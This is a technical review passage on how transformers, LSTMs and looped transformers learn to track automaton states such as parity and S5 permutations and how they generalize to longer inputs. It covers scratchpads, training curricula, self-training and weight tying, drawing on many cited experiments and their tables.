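Changing the written states showed that the models relied on the most recent one. The next prediction was still almost always right when an earlier state was wrong, but accuracy fell to 1.7% when the most recent state was wrong. This is expected of an iterative solution, but it also makes the method fragile. In a group, the same symbol never takes two different states to the same next state, so an error persists until another error cancels it. Training on examples with wrong states raised the 1.7% accuracy to 89.6%, apparently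 because the model learned to recover the true state from its internal vectors.

The learned lookup also worked when the input symbols changed. The researchers trained models on sequences drawn from only part of a group, such as the reorderings in A5 that move three objects in a cycle, then tested them on sequences drawn from the whole group. The models generalized perfectly, which would be surprising if they had relied only on a pattern in the input symbols.

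The results were different on longer sequences. The table shows the share of sequences on which a model got every state right, after training without positional encoding on sequences of up to 20 symbols.

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written states | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

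At steps beyond the longest training sequence, the models activated far fewer of the correct neurons. This may be because attention delivered the wrong symbol, so that a working lookup gave the wrong state. Zhang, Du and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause open. On slightly longer sequences, neuron activation became more accurate again in the last few steps. They take this as a hint that activating the right neurons may not be the main limit.

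### When attention stays focused

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analysed the search mathematically. In their task, every intermediate state belongs to a named variable. A problem might read

b = g₁(a), c = g₂(b), d = g₃(c), a = 2,

where each g is an action that changes one state into another. The model then writes the values of b, c and d in turn. After writing b's value, it has to find the clause that computes something from b. It can do so by matching the name, without knowing where the clause stands.

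The proof covers a one-layer transformer without positional encoding. The MLP first learns from one-step problems to apply an action to a state. Attention then learns from two-step problems to find the right action and the current state.

How far the result extends depends on the actions. In the favourable case, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with rotations of a six-position wheel or the "keep" and "flip" of parity. A transformer trained on one and two steps is then almost always right on problems of up to roughly d^c steps, where d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

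In the harder case, the actions are all the reorderings of a set of objects, and the state is the place of one object. With five objects, 24 of the 120 reorderings move an object from one given place to another, so a randomly chosen wrong clause gives the right answer one time in five. Training therefore does less to discourage attention to wrong clauses, and attention ends up less focused. The weaker focus matters more in longer problems because they contain more irrelevant clauses. In this case, the theorem guarantees only that the transformer can handle problems twice as long as those in training.

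The difference comes from how the actions relate to the states, as well as from the group. If the state were the complete arrangement of the five objects, as in permutation composition, exactly one reordering would lead from any given state to any other.

Huang, Wen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on five-step problems. The transformers were nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps when the actions were rotations of a six-position wheel, but accuracy fell much sooner when they were reorderings of five objects. Attention to the correct action weakened at later steps in the reordering task and stayed fairly even for rotations. Attention to the current state showed the opposite pattern, so the researchers only conjecture that finding the action limits how long a problem the transformers can solve.

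They also extended the range without supplying new correct answers. They had a model trained on five-step problems write out the states for ten-step problems, then trained it further on that output. Repeating this for 20 and 40 steps produced a model that was nearly perfect at up to 160 steps, even with reorderings. They proved that, in their setting, each round doubles the solvable length, up to a limit set by the number of variable names. The method works because the model is still reliable at twice its training length, so its answers are accurate enough to train on.

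The paper presents this as the first proof that gradient descent can teach a constant-depth transformer to solve problems as hard as tracking S5. The proof relies on simplifications, such as training the MLP and attention separately and allowing attention to compare only certain parts of each clause. The variable names also help a lot. In a plain string of bits, only position distinguishes one 1 from another, which may be why written states failed there so much sooner.

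### How far language models carry a state

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how long large language models can keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model then receives words and has to add their numbers to the total. Each step combines the last state with a new input, as in a finite automaton, but the total can grow without limit, so the number of states is not finite.

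In one experiment, the models received one word per turn and wrote the new total without reasoning first. This resembles the interleaved scratchpad of Liu and colleagues. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and never recovers from an error, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps. In practice, the chance of an error at each step rose as the task went on.

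To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still close to perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though each new answer was scored only on whether it updated the previous total correctly. Showing the models only the most recent turns improved their accuracy, just as removing old text had helped in the parity experiments of Anil and colleagues.

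Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, the Qwen3 reasoning models were about equally accurate however many errors the history contained. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Another experiment gave the models many words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could add more than six, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These were leading models in 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence of the value of written reasoning than of current limits.

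A network can in principle add many numbers in parallel rather than step by step, so Sinha and colleagues also tested products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they could multiply considerably longer chains. The entries of a product can become large, so these results also reflect skill at arithmetic.

Extra computation in parallel helped much less. For one model, the researchers generated many direct answers and took the most common one, which used about as many tokens as written reasoning would have but brought only a small improvement. None of these experiments measures length generalization in the strict sense, because the lengths of similar tasks in the models' training data are unknown.

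### Labels and time

Training on written states normally requires the correct state after every symbol. A program can supply these for a toy automaton, but for a conversation or real software, someone would have to define the states and label them. The self-training method of Huang, Wen and colleagues reduces this labeling because only the shortest problems need correct labels.

Missing labels can also hurt transformers that predict a state at each input token. When Liu and colleagues randomly hid some of the states during training, accuracy on S5 fell as the labels became sparser, although accuracy on parity held up. An LSTM learned both tasks perfectly even with few labels. (The choice of format can also change how many training examples a transformer needs.)

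Writing out the states also makes the transformer slower to run. During training, it can process all positions in parallel because the correct states are already available, but at inference it has to finish one state before it can start the next. For a string of 1,000 symbols, a 12-layer transformer that writes every state goes through 12,000 layers in sequence, compared with 12 if it answers directly. Liu and colleagues point out that their scratchpad gives up the whole speed advantage of a shortcut.

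Leaving out some of the states could recover part of that advantage. Zhang, Du and colleagues randomly removed intermediate states from the training data and found that the models learned to work one or two states ahead. The later states appeared in later layers, and suppressing a skipped state also removed the one after it, so the models were still computing the skipped states inside the network. The number of layers presumably limits how many states a model can skip this way.

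Zhang, Du and colleagues also trained transformers with blank "pause" tokens, which add computation but don't record states. This helped less than writing out the states. The models handled somewhat longer sequences than an ordinary transformer, but they too failed to learn the task as the sequences grew, even when training included those lengths.

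## Can the choice and order of training data repair it?

An alternative to writing out the states in each training example is to keep the task as it is and change which examples the transformer sees, or their order. For instance, training can include more lengths or more varied counts, or present short sequences before long ones. Such changes can extend the range of lengths that a transformer handles, but on automata this happens mostly because the transformer has trained on the test lengths, not because it extrapolates to them. The largest study of the question found almost no extrapolation in transformers.

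### How many examples are enough?

That study is *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, by Ebrahimi, Defferrard, Panchal and Memisevic. Their main task is adding numbers modulo m, for nine values of m from 2 (parity) to 100, and they repeated part of the work with S5. They compared three ways of choosing sequence lengths up to a maximum L:

- **Fixed:** every sequence has length L.
- **Uniform:** all lengths from 2 to L are equally common.
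- **Short-to-long:** the training set takes all the available sequences of length 2, then those of length 3, and so on until it is full.

For each combination, the researchers searched for the smallest training set sufficient to learn the task. They trained up to 15 networks at each training-set size, with different learning rates and random starting points, and accepted the size if at least one network was almost perfect on new sequences in the same range of lengths. The search took more than 200,000 training runs, with training sets of up to 16 million sequences.

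The table shows results for sums modulo 5 with a maximum length of 30. Dense-SSM is a recurrent network in which each symbol selects a matrix that multiplies the hidden vector. A dash means no training set was large enough.

| Network and output format | Fixed | Uniform | Short-to-long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | – | – | – |
| Transformer, states predicted at each input token | 20,800 | – | – |
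| Transformer, states written after the input | 34 | 1,700 | – |
| LSTM, states predicted at each input token | 31 | 47 | 235 |
| LSTM, states written after the input | 44,000 | 2.1 million | – |
| Dense-SSM, final answer only | – | 1,100 | 163 |

Mixing sequence lengths made the task much harder for transformers that predicted the state at each token. With a maximum length of 20, a transformer needed about 9,200 sequences when all had length 20, but about 2 million when the lengths were mixed. When the transformer wrote the states after the input instead, it needed only about 1,700 mixed-length sequences. This last figure somewhat understates the difficulty, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier states when they checked each prediction, so an early mistake could not cause later ones.

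### Do the lengths share a solution?

A network that has learned one rule for all lengths should be able to use examples of one length to improve at the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this with a sharing factor,

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Here Nₙ is the number of sequences a network needs to learn length n alone, and N_joint is the number a single network needs to learn all the lengths together. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help the network learn the others. If it is about 1, learning the lengths together saves no data, and if it is below 1, training separate networks takes less data.

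For transformers that wrote out the states of sums modulo 5, κ was 0.28. A transformer trained only on length 5 needed 33 sequences, and one trained only on length 10 needed 30. If the other lengths need about as many, training a separate network for each length from 2 to 10 would take roughly 300 sequences in total. A single network trained on all nine lengths needed about 1,100.

In the other two formats, the transformers' sharing factor was about 1 or lower. The LSTM and Dense-SSM had sharing factors far above 1 when they gave only the final answer or predicted a state at each token, but about 1 when they wrote the states after the input. Results were similar on S5 and for transformers modelled on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

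The researchers conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. Their measure is indirect, though, because it counts training examples rather than examining the networks' internals. When the states come after the input, each input length requires looking back a different distance, so a network trained on nine lengths has nine distances to learn instead of one. A transformer could use the same state update at every length and still have a low sharing factor because it learns each distance separately.

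Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained every network on the largest training set available and tested it at twice the maximum training length. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no transformer scored above 0.04 with any format or mixture of lengths. The LSTM and Dense-SSM mostly scored 1.00 when they predicted a state at each token.

High sharing factors correlated with length generalization, even within one architecture. The LSTM had a high sharing factor and generalized when it predicted a state at each token, but had a low sharing factor and failed to generalize when it wrote the states afterwards. The correlation is based on a few architectures and formats, and on sharing factors for lengths of at most 10. It doesn't establish that increasing the sharing would make a transformer generalize.

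### Short sequences first

The short-to-long training sets show most clearly that almost complete coverage of the shorter lengths did not teach transformers to extrapolate to the next length. For sums modulo 20 with a maximum length of 5, transformers that wrote out the states needed about 168,600 sequences. There are 168,400 different sequences of two, three or four numbers (400 + 8,000 + 160,000), so the transformers succeeded only at about the point where five-number sequences entered the training set. For sums modulo 5 with a maximum length of 10, they needed about 2.4 million sequences, again about the number of all shorter ones.

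Dense-SSM, by contrast, needed only about 25 training sequences to learn sums modulo 5 when it predicted a state at each token, whether the maximum length was 10, 20 or 30. There are 25 possible sequences of two numbers, so nearly all its training examples must have had two or three numbers, and it extrapolated from these to sequences of 30.

Starting with short sequences also helped recurrent networks trained only on final answers. For parity with a maximum length of 30, the LSTM needed 16 sequences instead of 54, and Dense-SSM needed 12 instead of 70. Transformers did not benefit. At a maximum length of 10, they needed 913 sequences in the short-to-long setting and 549 with uniform lengths.

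A small short-to-long training set contains only short sequences, so this comparison changes the content of the data as well as its order. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests order alone. In its hardest task, several variables hold numbers, and each step either gives a variable a new value or swaps two variables. The researchers presented the same training sequences, which had 8 to 256 steps, either in random order or in order of sensitivity, which is the number of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the result.

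The ordering made almost no difference to transformers without positional encoding, and only slightly improved those with RoPE at the training lengths. Since transformers did not fully learn this task even at those lengths, the test is weak evidence about whether a better order could improve extrapolation in a network that has learned its task.

Transformers did learn an easier version in which every step assigns a value. Without positional encoding, accuracy fell immediately beyond 256 steps, but with RoPE it held up to roughly ten times that length. A transformer trained on a wide range of lengths can therefore extrapolate a long way on some state-tracking tasks. But in the 125-language experiment in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, which also used mixed lengths, transformers still failed on languages without a C-RASP program.

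### More varied counts

Training data can also vary the number of ones more than fair bits do. If each 40-bit string gets its own probability of a one, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every count from 0 to 40 is equally likely. About 12% of strings (5/41) then have at least 36 ones, compared with about one in 11 million for fair bits. The possible counts are also equally likely after any number of bits, so low counts occur at late positions too.

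This would remove the gaps in the counts at the training length, but an 80-bit string could still have 60 ones. The 30-bit test of Anil and colleagues suggests that covering the training range evenly would not help with such counts, since their models stayed at chance outside that range.

Most theoretical work on this kind of variety concerns how quickly a network learns. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied training data that mixes sparse inputs, which have few ones, with dense inputs. They proved that a two-layer network that sees the sparse inputs first can learn some parities in fewer training steps than fully connected networks need on the unordered mixture. The networks were not transformers, and the result doesn't concern longer inputs. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning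 Post-Training* (2025) reviews this and similar proofs and notes that they depend on tailored data, specialized architectures or non-standard training methods.

### Removing the written states gradually

Another curriculum starts with the automaton's states written out and removes them until the transformer answers directly. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested it on counters with various moduli and on the reorderings of three objects. Each input had 15, 20 or 25 symbols, and the main experiments used four-layer transformers.

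Transformers trained only on final states failed to learn these tasks, but those trained to write every state succeeded and were almost as reliable on inputs with unusual sums. The curriculum began with every state written out, then dropped the states from the training data one at a time, starting with the earliest. Many of the networks trained this way gave the final state directly with over 95% accuracy on new inputs like the training data, while the rest stayed near chance.

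Far fewer of these networks were accurate on inputs with unusual sums. In two runs, with counters modulo 3 and modulo 4, accuracy on such inputs fell progressively as states were dropped. The curriculum had made the shortcut easier to learn without removing its weakness to count shifts. (The test inputs had the same number of symbols as the training inputs, so these experiments don't measure length generalization.)

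Tsilivis and colleagues suspect the MLP is responsible. When every state is written out, the MLP only has to combine one state with one symbol. Once the states are gone, it has to find the remainder of a sum of many symbols, which may be hard to learn reliably from random inputs. They also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity through this curriculum and be correct on every input of the training length. In the proof, however, they fix the MLP in advance to output 0 for even whole numbers and 1 for odd ones, so the network doesn't have to learn the remainder step.

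The gradual order may not be essential, and the presence of easier examples may have helped more. The researchers also trained transformers on a single mixture in which the number of written states ranged from none to all, with a hint giving the length of the answer. The same network learned both to answer directly and to write out the states.

### Fewer or less detailed labels

Training with fewer state labels, which might push a transformer towards a more general rule, has mainly made learning harder, as Liu and colleagues found on S5. They also tried labels that appear at every position but reveal only part of the state. For S5, the label gave the place of one of the five objects, and for a counter modulo 4 it showed only whether the count was divisible by 4. Transformers predicted these partial labels with 99.6% and 99.9% accuracy, respectively. They can evidently learn from less informative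 labels, at least at familiar lengths, but long stretches without any label are harder.

In the extreme case, the only label is the final answer. Transformers that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained this way did not learn parity when the maximum length was 20 or 30, with any of the three length distributions. Anil and colleagues' much larger pretrained models did learn parity from final answers on strings of up to about 20 bits, so this isn't a strict limit.

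### Longer examples labelled by the network itself

A network can also label its own longer examples. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on correct answers to short problems and then had it answer slightly longer ones. They added these answers to the training data, trained the network further and repeated the process.

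For addition with the digits in reverse order, the correct answers went up to 16 digits. The network then extended its range by one digit per round until it was nearly perfect at 100 digits. For copying and reversing strings, the range grew from 10 symbols to more than 120.

The method depends on the network correctly answering problems slightly longer than those it has trained on, because its errors become training data for the next round. For addition in ordinary digit order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short, and once the researchers discarded unusually short answers, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

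For multiplication, they trained five networks and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On problems with five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from an average of 31% to 93.3%. A similar vote among three networks extended maze-solving from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30.

None of these is a standard automaton task. Reversed addition has a small state, the carry, but the old carry affects the new one only when the two digits add up to 9, as they do in 10 of the 100 possible pairs. In parity, every new state depends on the previous one. Discarding short answers would not help with parity, because wrong answers are as long as right ones. A transformer that answers parity directly also drops to chance soon after the training range ends, so it has few reliable answers to learn from.

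The self-training experiment of Huang, Wen and colleagues involved state tracking, but the conditions were favourable because the transformer wrote out its states and could find each action by a variable's name. The experiment also combined extrapolation with covering longer lengths in training. In their proof, each round extrapolates to twice the length, and the next round trains the network on its own answers at the new lengths.

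Lee and colleagues compare self-training with priming, which adds a few correctly labeled long examples to the training data. Earlier work found that priming could extend multiplication to longer numbers. Lee and colleagues point out that this isn't strictly out-of-distribution generalization, because the model has trained on some long examples.

### Longer examples of a related task

The longer examples can also come from a different task. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trains a transformer on two related tasks at once, one with short inputs and the other with longer ones. The transformer can then handle the first task at lengths it saw only in the second task. The experiments cover arithmetic, string manipulation and mazes, but not automata.

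Chang and Bisk's counting experiment is closer to parity. Training on longer rows of *b*'s helped transformers count rows of *a*'s longer than any they had seen, although the *b*'s had already covered those counts. A transformer that tracks parity by counting might benefit in the same way, but it would still need the right remainder for every new count.

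## How does a looped transformer learn a step it can repeat?

Changing the training data leaves a transformer with the same number of layers for every input. A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so a longer input can get more computation without new weights. This helps only if the block learns a step that still works after more repetitions than in training. One training method teaches the block such a step for parity by matching the number of loops to the length of the string.

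### One block, many loops

Let e be the input vectors, one for each symbol, and let B be a block of one or more transformer layers. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, study two versions of the looped transformer:

- With input injection: h₀ = 0 and hₖ₊₁ = B(hₖ + e).
- Without input injection: h₀ = e and hₖ₊₁ = B(hₖ).

After K loops, the network reads its answer from the last h. Because h contains a vector for every position, each loop updates the whole sequence at once.

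Input injection adds the original input vectors again at every loop. Without it, the hidden state h has to preserve both intermediate results and whatever the network still needs from the input. With or without input injection, a block of L layers looped K times has an effective depth of L × K layers but stores the weights of only L.

The design goes back to *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018), which used one block to update all positions repeatedly. In one version, the network learned when to stop updating each position. After training on 40-digit sequences, a Universal Transformer copied 35% of 400-digit sequences without error, compared with 3% for an ordinary transformer.

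### Parity as a repeated step

RASP-L has no loops, and there is no known RASP-L program for parity. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, by Fan, Du, Ramchandran and Lee, therefore defines a larger class of programs called n-RASP-L. Such a program repeats the same step T(n) times on an input of length n, with optional processing before and after. The step is an ordinary RASP-L program that doesn't change with n, so a fixed number of layers can carry it out.

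For parity, T(n) = n. The program keeps a copy of the input and a row of partial answers, which are all 0 at the start. At each step it shifts the copy one place to the right, then combines it with the partial answers by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The final answer appears at a marker just after the string. For 1011, the program runs as follows:

| Loop | Copy of the input, before the marker | Bit now at the marker | Answer at the marker |
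|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 XOR 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 XOR 1 = 1 |

The bits reach the marker in reverse order, which doesn't affect parity. (For permutations, the step would have to place each new permutation before the ones already combined.) The program never counts the 1s, and it moves bits only one place at a time. A longer string therefore takes more loops, but the program doesn't have to compute remainders for unfamiliar counts or attend over unfamiliar distances.

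Fan and colleagues give similar programs for copying n symbols in n steps and for adding two n-digit binary numbers in n + 1 steps.

### Supervising only the final answer

Fan and colleagues train the network using only the input, the correct final answer and the number of steps, T(n). They run the block exactly T(n) times and compute the loss by comparing only the last loop's output with the correct answer. A network could also learn the step from examples that show the correct result of every loop, but those examples require the same detailed labels as a scratchpad.

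For 1011, the loss therefore applies only after the fourth loop. For a three-bit string it applies after the third, and for a two-bit string after the second. The same weights have to produce the right answer for each of these lengths after the matching number of loops.

Using the same block on every loop, for strings of different lengths, favours a reusable step. In an ordinary deep network, each layer can specialize in its own part of the computation. In a looped transformer, the block that finishes a three-bit string on its third pass must also leave a four-bit string ready to be finished by one more pass. Processing one more bit per loop meets this requirement for every length with a single rule, while a separate method for each length would have to fit into the same small block.

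But the loss doesn't require the block to process one bit per loop. The block could process several bits in the first few loops and then hold the answer, or h could record how many loops have passed so that the block behaves differently at each loop. Solutions like these can be perfect on every training length and still fail at loop numbers that did not occur in training.

The method also assumes that T(n) is known for every training example. For parity, it is the length of the string, but a task without a known step-by-step solution may have no obvious value. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't require this information, though it is less demanding than supplying all the intermediate states. In their main tests they also supplied the number of loops, although they found that the network's confidence could be used to choose it. Learned stopping can work less well.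 In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer barely increased its number of loops on problems that needed more steps.

### Results on longer strings

Fan and colleagues looped a single transformer layer without positional encoding to compute parity. They trained it on random strings of up to about 20 bits, starting with the shortest. Its average accuracy over five training runs was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits, whereas Anil and colleagues' far larger models, trained on similar lengths, had failed on strings of up to 40 bits.

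Fan and colleagues compared their method with three transformers that gave the answer one token at a time:

- **A deep untied transformer.** It had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, each with its own weights. For parity, this meant 20 layers.
- **The same transformer with pause tokens.** It processed 20 blank tokens before answering.
- **A tied transformer with a fixed number of loops.** It applied the block 20 times to every input.

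The network with a variable number of loops extrapolated better than any of the alternatives tested. On copying and addition, it was still almost perfect on inputs 10 symbols longer than any in training, where ordinary token-by-token prediction failed. Tying the weights with a fixed 20 loops improved length generalization on copying, addition and multiplication. Pause tokens helped slightly on two other tasks.

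The variable-loop network gave its whole answer at once after the last loop, so output format also differed in the comparison. To remove this difference, the researchers tested other networks that used the same format. Varying the number of loops generally worked better than fixing it, so sharing weights does not explain the whole improvement. A deep network without shared weights was less accurate on addition even at the training lengths, which suggests that it was also harder to train.

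Removing input injection generally made length generalization worse. The effect was clearer on addition, counting ones in binary and listing a string's distinct symbols than on parity. The parity program doesn't need input injection, because the shifting copy holds every bit the program has yet to use. But a trained network may lose some of that information, and Fan and colleagues suggest that input injection prevents this.

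The extra loops take a lot of computation. Each loop processes the whole string again, and the computation for attention grows with the square of the string's length. Parity also needs as many loops as there are bits, so the total computation grows with the cube of the length, while a recurrent network's grows linearly.

### Inside a trained loop

High accuracy on long strings doesn't show that a network has learned the shift-and-XOR program. Liang and colleagues studied networks trained with Fan and colleagues' method on tasks where a series of operations changes a state. In their main task, the state is an entity in an artificial knowledge graph, and each operation is a relation that leads from one entity to another. Training inputs had up to 11 relations, and the researchers supplied only the final answer.

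These networks learned a repeatable step without shifting the input. The current entity stayed at the answer position, and attention from that position moved to the next relation at each loop. When the researchers applied the output layer to that position after each loop, it gave the correct intermediate entity every time, even on inputs longer than those in training.

They then replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a different example. The network usually applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. This is strong evidence that the loop performs one transition, like the function δ in a semiautomaton.

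The networks had no positional encoding, so they needed another way to identify which relation came next. Liang and colleagues found that each relation's vector changed once the network had used that relation. If they gave a relation its "used" vector too early, the network skipped it. Doing this to the fourteenth relation in a longer input reduced accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between "ready" and "used" vectors restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without interference. They had measured that difference on relations 5 to 11, so the same signal worked beyond the training range.

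They found the same kind of step in networks trained on randomly generated semiautomata. On some of these tasks, however, the networks gave correct final answers on longer inputs even though many of the earlier states were hard to recover from their vectors. This can happen when different states lead to the same final state, because the network can then be correct without distinguishing them. In parity and permutation composition it must distinguish them, because no symbol takes two different states to the same state.

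Liang and colleagues also studied looped transformers without input injection, trained with a loop count that didn't depend on input length. On the knowledge-graph task, these transformers passed the state along from one relation's position to the next. The two kinds of network also differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether input injection caused the difference in how they handled the state.

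### When training misses the step

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to output the running product at every position in a sequence of group elements. With one loop per symbol, the successful networks solved about one more position at each loop. On the group A5, only 8 of 22 training runs succeeded, and the others never got past the second position.

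For S5, the hard part was learning a single step, which is combining two permutations. A small looped transformer had not learned to do this after 40,000 training steps, while a wider one learned it in 6,500. The researchers then trained the wider network on pairs for longer before moving on to longer sequences. All ten runs with this curriculum learned the task and got at least 92% of sequences entirely right at twice the training length.

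Chance also affected whether networks trained on parity worked on longer strings. Four networks trained on strings of up to 32 bits all computed the running parity perfectly at that length. Two of them still got at least 96% of 128-bit strings entirely right, while the other two scored 0% at 64 bits. All four had the same architecture, data and number of loops per symbol, so the difference came from the random initial weights and other randomness in training.

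In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues applied Fan and colleagues' training rule to a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters, looping its middle eight layers. They trained it on S5 sequences of up to 16 moves, running one loop per move and supervising only the final answer. Its extrapolation factor was 1.48, lower than the 1.62 of the same model without looping. However, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops and started from a pretrained model, so this isn't a direct replication of the original experiment.

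In another experiment, they found that the result can depend heavily on which model training starts from. They trained a looped model on A5, with the correct intermediate state as the target at each loop and the size of its internal vectors held constant. When training started from the original language model, the looped model reached an extrapolation factor of 16, the highest the test could measure. When training started from a model that already solved 16 moves in a single pass, it reached only about 1.4. The second model apparently kept the shortcut it had already learned, even though the architecture and the training targets both favoured a repeatable step.

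### What weight tying contributes

Tying the weights lets the network run more steps on longer strings. The evidence is mixed on whether tying also helps when a tied and an untied network have the same effective depth.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared networks with an effective depth of 12 layers but different numbers of distinct sets of weights. One set means that all the layers are tied, and 12 means that none are. The networks trained on sequences of up to 32 symbols. The table shows their average accuracy per position, in per cent, at 64 symbols. (S4 is the group of all reorderings of four objects.)

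| Group and comparison | 1 set | 2 sets | 3 sets | 4 sets | 6 sets | 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, equal width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| S4, equal number of parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A5, equal width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| A5, equal number of parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Full tying did slightly worse than no tying when the networks had equal width and so used about the same amount of computation. It did better only when the researchers narrowed the untied layers to keep the number of parameters equal, which also reduced those layers' computation. The researchers conclude that reusing weights is a helpful bias. These figures support that conclusion for a fixed number of parameters, but not for a fixed amount of computation.

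All the scores are low, unsurprisingly for so few layers. A step-by-step method would have to process more than five symbols per pass to cover 64 symbols in 12 passes. Tying the weights without adding loops for longer inputs therefore loses most of the advantage of a repeatable step.

Looping showed a clearer benefit at equal computation on a different task. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a shuffled list of links that joined 16 nodes into a cycle. The transformers had to name the node 1 to 15 hops from a given start. The researchers compared a four-layer block looped eight times, with about 3 million parameters, to an untied 32-layer transformer with about 26 million. Both used almost the same computation per training step. The table shows how many of five training runs solved the task at each learning rate.

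| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The untied transformer could evidently represent a solution, but training found one over a narrower range of learning rates than with the looped transformer. Some of this difference may come from the signal the looped transformer received for the current loop, or from its different weight initialization. Training covered every number of hops in the test, so the experiment measures how easily each network learns the task, not length generalization.

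The successful looped and untied networks also solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the intermediate nodes from the networks' internal vectors. In most of the looped networks, about one more hop became readable at each loop, given enough loops. In one successful untied network working on a four-hop problem, the classifiers could read none of the nodes along the path in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30. Training untied networks with extra supervision at three intermediate layers spread the hops over more of the layers. Gradual progress therefore doesn't require tied weights, although the looped networks achieved it without the extra supervision.

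It is still uncertain why tying weights should make learning easier. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, Gong, Liu and Teng (2025) conjecture that it changes the shape of the loss surface, so that the network keeps making progress on difficult patterns after it has learned the simple ones. Their main experiment compared one attention layer with three loops of the same layer, so the looped network also used more computation.

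Any such benefit depends on the task. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites a result that a looped block nearly matches an untied transformer of the same effective depth on many synthetic reasoning problems, which suggests that depth matters more than tying for those problems. On ordinary text, *CHASE* (2026) found that untied models predicted the next token better than looped models using the same amount of computation.

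## How many loops does a longer input need?

A looped transformer that runs one loop per symbol is slow, because a string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 loops in sequence. In theory, ten loops would be enough for any finite automaton, but training has mostly produced networks that process a fixed number of symbols per loop, so longer inputs need proportionally more loops. On parity, a network can give the wrong answer if it stops even one loop too early or too late.

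### Constant, logarithmic and linear schedules

A loop schedule sets the number of loops for an input of n symbols. A constant schedule gives every input the same number, so the network has a fixed depth and the limits of ordinary transformers apply to it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains why a fixed number of extra loops only postpones the problem. If each state depends on the one before it in an arbitrary way, each has to appear in a later layer than the one before, and a long enough input needs more layers than the network has.

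| Schedule | 20 symbols | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, for example 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Logarithmic, ⌈log₂ n⌉ | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Linear, n | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

Fewer loops do not always mean fewer layers. The best-known logarithmic construction repeats a block of eight layers and adds nine more at the end, so it uses 49, 65 and 89 layers for inputs of 20, 100 and 1,000 symbols. The parity network of Fan and colleagues loops a single layer, so it uses 20, 100 and 1,000 layers for the same inputs. The logarithmic construction has fewer layers only when the input is longer than about 60 symbols.

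### Why log n loops can be enough

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that for every regular language, some looped transformer recognizes inputs of length n with ⌈log₂ n⌉ repetitions, using the same weights at every length. The construction uses the tree method, with an MLP as the lookup table for combining two results.

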